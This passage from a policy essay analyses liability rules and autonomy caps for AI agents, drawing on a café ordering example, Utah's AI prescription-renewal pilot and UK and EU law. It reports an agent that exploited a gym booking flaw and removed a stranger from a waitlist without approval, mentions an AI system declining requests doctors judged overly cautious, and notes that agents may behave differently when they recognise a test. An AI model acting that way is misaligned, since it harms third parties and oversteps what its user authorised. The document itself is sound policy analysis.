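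The objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary goods, because EU consumers can already withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A shop that must take back unwanted shoes anyway loses little if it must also take back shoes that an assistant bought by mistake. The objection is strongest where the right of withdrawal doesn't apply, as with perishable food, custom-made goods or a hotel room for a fixed date. There, the law could hold the consumer to the contract and give her a claim against the assistant's supplier, which is better placed than the seller to prevent the mistake and can spread the cost over many users.

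### Three meanings of "unexpected"

Businesses can agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose, written in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft, not yet approved by the European Law Institute. Two businesses could include the terms in a framework contract that governs their later orders, or a platform could add them to the conditions that all its users accept.

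Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does, with possible exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The parties can choose between three definitions. An outcome is unexpected if it

- falls outside the parameters or purposes set by the contract;
- was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract; or
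- deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

Suppose the framework contract between the café and the roaster lets an agent order coffee for the café but sets no maximum. By the first definition, the order for 400 kilos is not unexpected, and the café must pay. The owner could argue that buying coffee that will go stale doesn't serve the contract's purpose, but the roaster could reasonably reply that it delivered what the agent ordered. By the standard of reasonable expectation, she probably doesn't have to pay, since the usual order is 40 kilos. If her own settings decide, she doesn't have to pay either, because the agent exceeded her €1,000 limit.

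The results change with small changes in the facts:

| Facts | Contract's parameters | Reasonable expectation | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maximum in the contract, and the owner must approve orders above €1,000 | Café pays | Café probably doesn't pay | Café doesn't pay |
| The contract caps orders at 100 kilos, and the owner has set no limit | Café doesn't pay | Café probably doesn't pay | Café pays |
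| No maximum in the contract, and the owner raised her limit to €10,000 at Christmas and forgot to lower it | Café pays | Café probably doesn't pay | Café pays |
| As in the first row, but the café buys 400 kilos every March for a festival | Café pays | Café probably pays | Café doesn't pay |

A limit in the contract is the most predictable kind, because both sides can read it, but someone has to think of including it. The draft also requires each party to make its system's settings match the contract's parameters. In the second row, the owner would have broken that obligation by setting no limit, so the roaster might claim compensation from her even though she needn't pay for the coffee.

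Relying on the user's settings makes the roaster bear the risk of a limit he can't see. It might also encourage owners to set very low limits as insurance, although they would then receive many more approval requests.

The reasonable-expectation test works best when people forget to set or lower a limit, but it is also the most likely to end in a lawsuit. The roaster could argue that everyone knows language-model agents sometimes buy absurd quantities, as the Stockholm agent did with rubber gloves, so a blunder is to be expected from a system "of this nature". If a court accepted this argument, the test would give users less protection as their agents became less reliable.

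For a small café, a maximum quantity written into the contract would probably work best, with reasonable expectation as a fallback. Telling the roaster that the café never orders more than 100 kilos at once reveals much less than telling him the highest price it would pay.

The draft also offers four versions of what happens after an unexpected outcome. The first automatically releases the café from the deal. The second lets the café object promptly, but leaves the decision to both parties, so the roaster can in effect refuse. The third requires the café to give prompt notice of whether it wants the deal. The fourth also requires prompt notice, and the café must pay if it doesn't give it.

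Without a deadline, the owner could watch the price of coffee, then keep the 400 kilos if it rose or call the order a mistake if it fell. The last version prevents this most clearly, but the draft doesn't specify how prompt the notice must be or when the time starts to run. The time should start when she could reasonably have discovered the order. In this example, that is Thursday, when the van arrives, or earlier if the platform sent her an alert.

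An owner who brings her own assistant also risks using a system that her contract doesn't allow. The contract may list the systems that either party may use. In one version of the draft, a party that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of that system's actions and compensates the other party for the other party's losses. The parties can also agree that anyone who uses an unlisted system loses the exception for unexpected outcomes. A platform could use such a list to keep rival agents out.

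### Authorised ends, unauthorised means

These terms bind only the parties to the contract, but an agent can also harm someone who never agreed to them. On 10 August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the Australian broadcaster ABC reported such a case, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. A man named Andrew had asked his AI agent to book him into a popular gym class.

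Andrew's AI agent used a security flaw it found to book gym classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent removed a stranger from the list, which it could do because the system did not check whether users were cancelling their own bookings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, noted that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

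Andrew had authorised the agent to get him a better place on the list, but not the way it did so. The directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. The Model Law offers little help here. It can attribute the agent's bookings to Andrew, and the gym could cancel any that broke its terms, but the stranger who lost a place has no contract with Andrew and wants to know who is responsible.

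If Andrew had employed a human assistant who did this, he might have been liable under *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. An employer can be liable even for methods he never authorised. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains why the rule doesn't easily extend to AI agents. It applies only when the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as trespass or negligence, and software cannot commit a tort if it has no legal duties to breach. The institute would prefer courts and legislatures to reason about AI systems in their own right. The usual approach, treating the agent as a human and asking what wrong that human committed, may hide important differences between humans and AI agents.

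Without such a rule, the stranger would have to show that a person or company was at fault. Andrew made an innocent request. The company behind the agent let it exploit a security flaw without asking, and the gym ran a system that allowed any customer to cancel another's booking. The company and the gym seem mostly at fault, and their shares depend on how foreseeable the agent's behaviour was and how basic the flaw was.

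Asking Andrew for approval might have helped, but only if the request described how the agent would move him up the waiting list. He would surely have agreed to move up, but he might have refused if he had known that the agent would remove another customer to make room. The directorate advises people to keep a human in the loop, especially where an agent may interact with third-party services or other users. Even Andrew's informed approval would not have made the removal acceptable, because he had no right to the other customer's place.

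The café could face the same situation if the owner tells her agent to get the oat drink delivered before Saturday and the agent cancels another café's delivery slot on the wholesaler's website. A sensible rule would forbid an agent to change anyone else's booking, account or order, even if its principal approves.

### Moving liability from user to developer

One proposal would shift liability from the user to the developer as an agent's autonomy rises. The user would be liable at level 1 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where she makes every decision, and the developer would be liable at level 5, where the user only observes. At the levels in between, they would share the loss.

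This idea is appealing because it puts the cost on whoever can prevent the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues more generally that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and build protections before release. Suppose the café has a 0.2% chance each year of a mistaken order that costs €4,500, an expected loss of €9. The platform could compare every order with the café's past orders for €1 a year. The owner could catch the mistake by reading all 150 of her yearly orders, at about €0.33 each, or €50 in total. Only the platform's check costs less than the expected loss, but the platform has less reason to pay for it if the owner bears that loss.

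An agent's level of autonomy is a poor measure of who could have prevented a particular mistake. Even an agent at the lowest level can mislead an owner by filling in 400 where she asked for 40, and one at the highest level can carry out a reckless instruction exactly as given. It would also be odd to hold the developer of an agent that can spend €150 a week on milk without approval to a stricter standard than the developer of one that can sign leases after a single click of approval.

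The rule could also make approval worse. If asking the owner for approval moves an agent down a level and shifts part of the liability back to her, the platform will ask for approval more often. She would then pay for mistakes in requests she had approved without reading. A developer should therefore get credit for approval requests only if it can show that they help people catch errors.

Users can also change the level of autonomy, as many Claude Code users did when they switched off approval requests. If full autonomy moved all liability to the developer, an owner would have little reason to choose a sensible budget or check her deliveries. Developers would then raise prices or refuse to offer the setting. The law could instead leave the owner responsible for the limits she chooses and make the platform responsible when the agent exceeds them. In the coffee case, the platform would pay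 because its software exceeded her limit.

"Developer" is ambiguous too, since the company that trained the model, the purchasing platform and a separate tool provider may all have contributed. Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, assign liability differently. The strict liability bill would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, and would exempt deployers and end users. It would not cover a mistaken coffee order, which is far below that threshold. The product liability bill, described in a separate summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), would treat the model developer as the manufacturer unless someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Under this bill, developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable according to their contribution to the harm, and a company could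 not defend itself by arguing that its AI had acted on its own.

Both bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. This matters for small platforms, which can rarely negotiate with their model supplier, and for cafés further down the supply chain.

Liability may also lead developers to keep quiet about failures that could help a claimant. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes an approach that would exempt companies from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosures about their systems. Regulators would learn more, but the stranger in the gym would get no compensation. An exemption that covered fines but not compensation might keep some of the benefit with less harm to victims.

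### American proposals

Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to make developers liable. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Federal and state attorneys general and private claimants could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. The roaster's unwanted sale would fit defective design better than failure to warn, because a warning that agents make mistakes wouldn't have stopped the order.

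In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that it would clarify developers' liability for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy support the Act. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and were still asking for advice on the bill's text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

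The gym case seems to be the kind of case such a rule is meant for. The stranger was a third party, and Andrew had not intended the removal. If the agent ran on a model covered by the Act, the stranger could seek compensation from the model's developer without proving that Andrew was careless. But few people would sue over one place in a gym class, so the rule would have little effect on small harms without class actions or a public enforcer.

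The coffee order is less clear. The owner is the agent's user, so her €4,500 loss would probably fall outside the rule. The roaster is a third party under agency law, but he is also a willing seller who may have been paid in full. The final text would have to specify whether he counts as a third party under the rule.

It would also have to settle whose intention matters. If "unintended" means unintended by the developer, a developer might have to pay when a thief uses its model to rob someone, since it didn't intend the robbery either. If it means unintended by the user, people would have a reason to give vague instructions and leave the methods to the agent. A better test might be whether the user requested the harmful act or knew that the agent would probably commit it. Under that test, Andrew would not be responsible for the first stranger his agent removed, but he would be responsible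 for the next one if he saw what the agent had done and then asked it to move him up another list.

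## Whether the law should cap autonomy, and how a cap could work

Liability rules determine who pays after an agent has done damage, whereas an autonomy cap limits in advance how much anyone may let an agent do without a human. Under a cap, the café owner might not be allowed to let her agent sign supply contracts unsupervised, even if she understood the risk and was willing to bear it. The law overrides private choices like this in other areas. For example, a car owner can't waive the brake test, because faulty brakes also endanger other people on the road.

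### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the harm that agents do falls on people who never agreed to their use.
2. Principals underrate this harm or can't judge it.
3. Liability comes too late to prevent the harm, or the victim can't collect.
4. The principal should therefore not decide alone how much autonomy an agent has.

Agents can harm outsiders, as the gym case shows, but a law can forbid the harmful act itself, however much autonomy the agent has. A cap on autonomy is more useful when an act is harmful only in some circumstances, so lawmakers can't list it in advance as forbidden. For example, replacing one oat drink with another is harmless in most cafés but dangerous in a few, so someone has to judge whether it is safe in a particular café.

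There is good evidence that principals misjudge agents. Many Claude Code users switched off approval requests, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. The owner also sees only her own café, so she will almost certainly never experience a fault that affects one café in 5,000 each year, while the platform may see it several times. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* adds that organisations can trust employees with wide discretion partly because professional duties, careers and reputations restrain them. Software has none of these, so an owner who is used to human staff may trust it too much.

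A cap may return the decision to the owner, whom the argument for a cap describes as a poor judge. If she can't assess the risk of a contract, making her click "approve" won't protect anyone. A cap can avoid this problem by requiring approval from a qualified reviewer, such as a doctor who checks prescriptions, instead of accepting any human's click. But qualified reviewers are expensive, and an owner who risks only her own money can fairly reply that the law lets her make bad bargains without an agent.

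The premise about liability is easiest to accept for injuries that money can't undo. Some victims will also struggle to collect compensation. In Utah, an AI service called Doctronic renews prescriptions under a state pilot. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) relays an analysis of the service's terms by Jaiswal and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The terms disclaim a doctor-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The developer, a contracted doctor, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient share responsibility. But the company carries malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies.

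Another difficulty is that a small company can lose no more than its assets, however much harm its agents cause. Suppose a platform has €2 million in assets and its agents have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing €50 million of harm. The expected harm is €50,000 a year, but the platform's own expected loss is only €2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

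A critic of capping autonomy would say that lawmakers should strengthen liability instead. They could require insurance, as they do for drivers, and void the caps on damages. Insurers would then charge more for riskier settings, and principals who valued the autonomy could pay for it. Courts would also look at what an agent did, while a regulator setting a ceiling has to guess the right level for thousands of uses beforehand. This is a good argument for coffee orders, but it is weaker for rare disasters, because insurers have little claims history from which to price them, and weaker still for deaths.

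The three premises support some public limit but don't show that it should fall on autonomy, so someone can accept all three and still reject a ceiling. A limit on authority is often better. If the café's agent can spend only €150 a week, a ceiling that made the owner approve each carton of milk would just add work. But limiting authority doesn't work when the dangerous act is the job itself. A system that renews prescriptions, for example, can't do its job without permission to renew them. For jobs like that, either a person has to check the decisions or somebody has to show that the system is reliable enough to run without that check.

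### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They argue that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent, and that the safety risks are the most worrying because they can kill people. On this view, the highest autonomy setting should not be available, even to a principal who chooses carefully.

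Feng and colleagues cite this position but do not go as far, because human involvement can make the result worse. In Anthropic's experiment, if a tester's approval had overridden the automated check, 800 dangerous commands that it blocked would have gone through.

Requiring a doctor to approve every prescription renewal takes doctors' time, and the wait can also harm patients. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, says patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he attributes about 30% of this problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. His company sells a way to renew prescriptions faster, and the figures don't show how many lives faster renewals would save.

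A blanket ban therefore seems too broad. It would cover the €150 milk agent, if its owner can only watch it and switch it off, as well as systems that could do serious damage. The case for a ban is much stronger for agents whose mistakes could kill people or spread faster than anyone can react. For those agents, whoever wants to remove the human should have to justify it.

### Autonomy certificates

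Feng and colleagues propose certificates as a way to apply a ceiling to individual agents. A certificate is a digital document that states the highest level, on their scale of five, at which an agent may operate with a given model, instructions and tools in a given setting. The procedure is as follows:

1. The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing.
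2. It also submits an "autonomy case", which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
3. The third party runs its own private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the case describes.
4. If it does, the third party issues a certificate for that level. If not, the developer has to revise the agent or the case.
5. When the agent's specifications or setting change, the certificate becomes invalid and the developer has to renew it, though a minor change can go through a faster review.

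The autonomy case is modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, but it proves something different. An autonomy case for the café's purchasing agent might show that the agent always asks the owner before it signs a contract, but it wouldn't show that the agent proposes good contracts.

The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company. A company paid by the developers it certifies has a reason to be lenient, so somebody would have to supervise the certifiers. A regulator could also assign each agent to a certifier at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one.

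Renewal may be the hardest part in practice. If the purchasing platform changed its model or tools eight times a year and each review took a month, its agent would lack a valid certificate for eight months of the year, unless the platform kept the old version running during reviews. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or build up a memory as they work would change every day. A workable scheme would have to define in advance which changes require renewal. Adding a tool for signing documents should, because it creates decisions that the tests never covered, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions should not.

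The developer stores the certificate with the agent's other data, where outside systems can read it. This could make a ceiling partly self-enforcing. If the certificate requires human approval for contracts, the roaster's ordering system could refuse a contract that the café's agent sends without proof of approval.

### Compulsion in China and persuasion in Singapore

China's Implementation Opinions on AI agents provide for stricter measures in sensitive sectors: filing with the authorities, mandatory standards and recalls. Filing lets a regulator know which agents exist and who runs them. A mandatory standard could cap autonomy, for example by barring agents from changing a patient's dose without a doctor's approval. A recall removes an agent from use after it has proved faulty.

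A company can recall a software agent from every customer within minutes, while a carmaker has to wait for owners to visit a garage. But if the platform withdrew the purchasing agent at seven on a Saturday morning, hundreds of cafés would suddenly have to do their own ordering that day. It would often be better for a recall to lower the agent's autonomy than to switch it off, so that the agent still prepared orders and the owner placed them.

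The force of these tools depends on the rules and standards that regulators write for each sector. The guidance from Singapore's IMDA is entirely voluntary, so it sets no legally binding cap on autonomy. This makes it easy to update, but the careless companies that a cap is mainly meant for can ignore it. The guidance could still gain some force if large customers wrote it into their contracts or courts used it to decide what reasonable care requires.

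### Permission that depends on current evidence

A certificate describes an agent on the day of the test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, from November 2026, describes a system that keeps recalculating what an agent may do. The principal sets an upper limit on its authority, which includes its autonomy. Within that limit, the agent has only as much authority as the current evidence justifies:

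effective authority at time *t* ≤ the principal's limit

A piece of evidence counts only if it is both valid and applicable. A test report is valid if it hasn't been withdrawn or expired, but it may still not apply to present conditions. The paper's example is a trading agent that evaluators tested in calm markets. When the market becomes volatile, the agent, its model and its passwords are unchanged, but the tests no longer show that it is safe. The system can then reduce the agent's trading limits, require human approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. The agent can get its authority back when the market calms down or new tests cover volatile markets.

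In the café, the platform might have tested its agent on ordinary weeks. Those tests would be a poor guide to how the agent would handle a street festival with five times the usual customers, so during the festival it would switch to asking the owner about each large order.

The design also handles permissions that go out of date while an action is waiting. A version number goes up by one every time the agent's authority changes. Suppose the agent gets permission for an order under version 41, but while the order is queued, new evidence reduces the agent's limit and the number becomes 42. A final check rejects the order because its permission belongs to version 41, and the order needs new permission to proceed. A system without this check might have sent the order on the earlier permission.

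So far the evidence comes from software tests with a simulated broker. These show that the mechanism can work in one field, but not that it prevents harm. People must still make the hardest judgment, which is how much authority a given piece of evidence justifies. A legislator could still use the mechanism, because the policy it applies can include regulators' requirements as well as the principal's. The law would set an outer limit, the principal could choose a lower one, and the evidence would determine what the agent may do within those limits at any given time.

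### Earning autonomy by record

Another approach is to base an agent's autonomy on its record. At first, a human approves every decision. The agent needs fewer approvals if its record is good, and more again if it makes serious mistakes. Employers treat new staff in much the same way. Unlike testing, this approach provides evidence from real cases rather than from a simulation that a model might recognise as a test. However, people can be harmed in the early cases if the human reviewer misses something.

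Such a rule has to specify what counts as a mistake, who checks, how many decisions are enough, and what makes the agent start again. The people running Utah's prescription pilot have had to settle all four questions.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's law lets the state suspend certain rules for a company that wants to test AI under supervision. Since January 2026, Doctronic's system has handled requests from Utah residents to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The patient chooses a medicine, answers some questions and pays $4.

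The state also limited the system to renewing what a licensed professional has already prescribed, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The system can't handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months, requires monthly reports that include how often doctors agree with the system, and lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

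The system earns autonomy in three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. All accounts give a figure of 250 for these reviews, but they differ on what it refers to. Fortune (2026) and Nonalgorithmic report that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* refer to the first 250 patients and mention no categories. The count per category seems more likely, since the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Accounts of the second phase also differ. Nonalgorithmic and Stanford FSI describe a retrospective review of the next 1,000 cases, while Fortune and Fierce Healthcare report that doctors will check a 10% sample.

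If doctors review 250 cases in total, spread evenly over 190 medicines, they will see one or two cases for each medicine before the system works alone.

The published results cover the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The score rises to 97% if a renewal counts as correct when either doctor accepted it. This method can only raise the score, because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had accepted. The doctors also worked for Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic reports that by November, ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's figures for the state.

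A record of 91% or even 97% is far from clean. Nonalgorithmic cites data from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the radio station KUER showing that, up to September, both doctors disagreed with the system in 13 renewals with safety concerns. The AI received 2,317 requests in that period and completed fewer than 600. The 13 cases are about 0.6% of all requests but more than 2% of the completed ones, and it isn't clear which comparison is fairer. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

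The system also declined to approve 28% of requests, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions, or about nine in every 100 requests, overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This would help patients, but the existing record would then describe an earlier version of the system. The newly approved requests would be ones it used to refer to a doctor, so its past approvals wouldn't show how safe the new ones are. At least for those requests, the system should have to build a new record.

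Utah's agreement with another company, Legion, sets clearer thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, and then with more than 99% of the next 1,000 in a retrospective review. Doctronic's published figures would fall short of the 98% threshold if both companies measure agreement the same way.

Doctors objected early to the Doctronic pilot. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the head of Utah's medical licensing board says its members learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of them called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address what happens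 when the reviews stop.

After that, the system will refer a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it. Some of the medicines need blood tests to be safe, and Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to the results. They write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The reviewing doctors would find this fault only if they looked at the blood tests themselves, because the system could have the fault and still follow its rules perfectly.

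### What a clean record proves

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the system may have been lucky. If *p* is the chance of an error in each case, the chance of no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

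For 250 cases the bound is about 1.2%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record would have been below 5%.

| Decisions without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors per 10,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Whether 1.2% is good enough depends on the consequences of an error. Most people could tolerate 119 wrong milk orders in 10,000, but nobody would accept 119 dangerous prescriptions. Legion's gates allow some disagreements, so passing one is weaker evidence than a clean record. The upper bound is about 3.6% with four disagreements in 250, which just passes the first gate, and about 1.6% with nine in 1,000.

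The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and similar, both to each other and to later cases, but real requests may not be. If only ten of the 250 concern a particular heart medicine, the upper bound for that medicine is about 26%, even with no errors in those ten. Errors can also have a common cause. If the system's data lacked a new drug warning, the system would be wrong that week about every patient who takes the drug.

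The bound also assumes that reviewers find every error. If they catch only 60%, the true error rate could be about 2% despite a clean record of 250. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it could be nearly 9%. Doctors who review prescriptions surely do better, but a regulator should measure their catch rate with planted errors before relying on the record.

Luck becomes a bigger problem when many companies apply. A system with a true error rate of 1% has about an 8% chance of a clean run of 250, so if a hundred such systems tried, about eight would pass. A company that could restart the count after each error would pass eventually, so the regulator has to count the failed attempts too.

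The café's agent places about 150 orders a year. After a perfect year its upper bound would be 2%, and it would need about 20 perfect years to bring the bound down to 0.1%. It signs perhaps two long contracts a year, so its own record on those will never be strong evidence. The platform could combine the records of thousands of cafés, which would provide enough cases but rely more heavily on those cases being similar. A good record with chains that buy standard coffee is weak evidence of how an agent would perform for a café with a handwritten agreement and a ten-year-old friendship.

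### How Britain authorises automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two questions instead of a scale of levels. The first is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular conditions, and the second is whether it needs a responsible user on board while doing so. The government can authorise a feature whether or not it needs such a user.

With a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle has to be fit to drive and ready to take over when the vehicle signals. The signal has to give her enough time to take over. While the feature is driving, she doesn't have to watch the road and is generally not liable for driving offences such as speeding. With "no user in charge", everyone on board can be a passenger, but a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. In both cases, a company named in the authorisation is responsible for how the vehicle drives,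 and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

Under the Act, a vehicle that is safe only while somebody monitors it, ready to intervene immediately, does not count as driving itself, and the driver stays responsible. This avoids a fault in many rules on AI oversight, which expect a person to sit idle for hours and then notice a mistake in a second. The law could treat the café's agent the same way. Either the owner would decide on contracts, with enough time and information to do so, or the platform would decide and be responsible for them. A platform that wanted the owner to be liable for contracts she approved with a click would have to show that she had really made the decision.

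The comparison has limits, because driving is one task with a familiar benchmark. The Act's goal is at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver, and nobody has defined an equivalent standard for buying coffee. Crashes are also easier to notice than a bad supply contract, which may look normal for years. Prescription renewal is closer to driving in both respects, because doctors already have standards and a regulator can compare the system with them.

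### Gaps in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not cap autonomy. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that even this framework fits agents poorly.

Their most basic criticism is that the Act regulates models and systems as if they were finished products with a stable level of risk. Its strictest duties depend on the intended purpose that the provider declares before sale, but an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change afterwards. For example, a purchasing agent's risk changes as soon as it receives a tool for screening job applicants, and the Act relies on the company to notice the change.

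Providers also mostly decide for themselves which risk category a system belongs in and whether it complies. The Act generally doesn't require a regulator to approve a system before it goes on sale, and it requires outside assessment only in limited circumstances. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The technical standards give methods for measuring accuracy but no minimum score, so a company can formally comply without anyone having decided how accurate an agent must be.

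Tool makers are largely outside the Act. The company behind a payment tool may determine what the café's agent can do, but it is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and its duties come mainly from private contracts. When something goes wrong, the model company, the platform and the tool maker may each be able to explain only part of it. The duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to the system, which is hard to establish when several systems contributed.

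Regulators may not have the staff to make up for this. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, and only some of them work on safety or enforcement. METR has about 30 employees, who work almost entirely on the risks of the most advanced agents. The AI Office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while the UK AI Security Institute pays $126,000 to $175,000 and AI companies pay far more. Certifying every agent on the European market would require many times the AI Office's current staff, or private certifiers.

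Gardhouse and colleagues would rely less on reports before sale and more on continuous monitoring of how agents behave in use. They also suggest pooling the information that the Act already collects, perhaps in the AI Office. Both seem necessary for a cap, because an agent that complied when it went on sale may exceed its permitted level a month later.

### Detecting an agent above its ceiling

An agent can exceed its ceiling without anyone deciding to break the law. The owner might switch off approval requests, an update might change a default, or the agent might pass a decision to a sub-agent that has no ceiling. A platform might also hide a breach deliberately. A regulator would therefore need more than one way to detect breaches.

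The simplest is to sample the records. Suppose the ceiling requires human approval for every contract longer than six months. An inspector picks *m* such contracts at random from all the platform's customers and asks for the proof of approval. If a share *q* of them went through without it, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If *q* is 5%, checking 59 contracts gives a 95% chance of finding a violation. If *q* is 1%, the same chance requires checking about 300. A small team of inspectors could do this if the list is complete and the approvals are genuine.

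Outside records can show whether the list is complete. A regulator in Utah could compare the number of renewals pharmacies received with the number doctors signed. In the café's case, wholesalers and payment companies have their own records of what the agent bought. A platform would find it hard to falsify all these records.

Inspectors could also pose as customers. They could open an account for an invented café, send its agent an attractive two-year contract, and see whether the agent asks for approval before signing. This tests the product customers use, which may differ from the copy the developer sent to the certifier. The café has to look real, because an agent may ask for approval only when it recognises a test. European market surveillance authorities already have powers that would help, including making unannounced inspections, buying product samples and, under certain conditions,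 accessing source code.

Approvals given without review are harder to catch. If an owner approves every contract within two seconds, the agent exceeds its ceiling in practice, even though the records show that each contract was approved. Since response times can mislead, a regulator could require the platform to plant a few bad contracts and report how many its customers stopped. If they stopped almost none, the regulator could treat the agent as one that acts without approval and hold the platform to the requirements for that higher level.

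None of these methods works for an agent that someone runs on her own computer with freely available software, because no platform keeps the records and the owner can delete any limit she finds in the code. The ceiling would have to be applied where the agent connects to other people's systems. A bank could refuse payments from an agent without a certificate, and a pharmacy could refuse its prescriptions. But a wholesaler who gets an ordinary-looking email asking for 40 kilos of coffee cannot tell that an agent wrote it.
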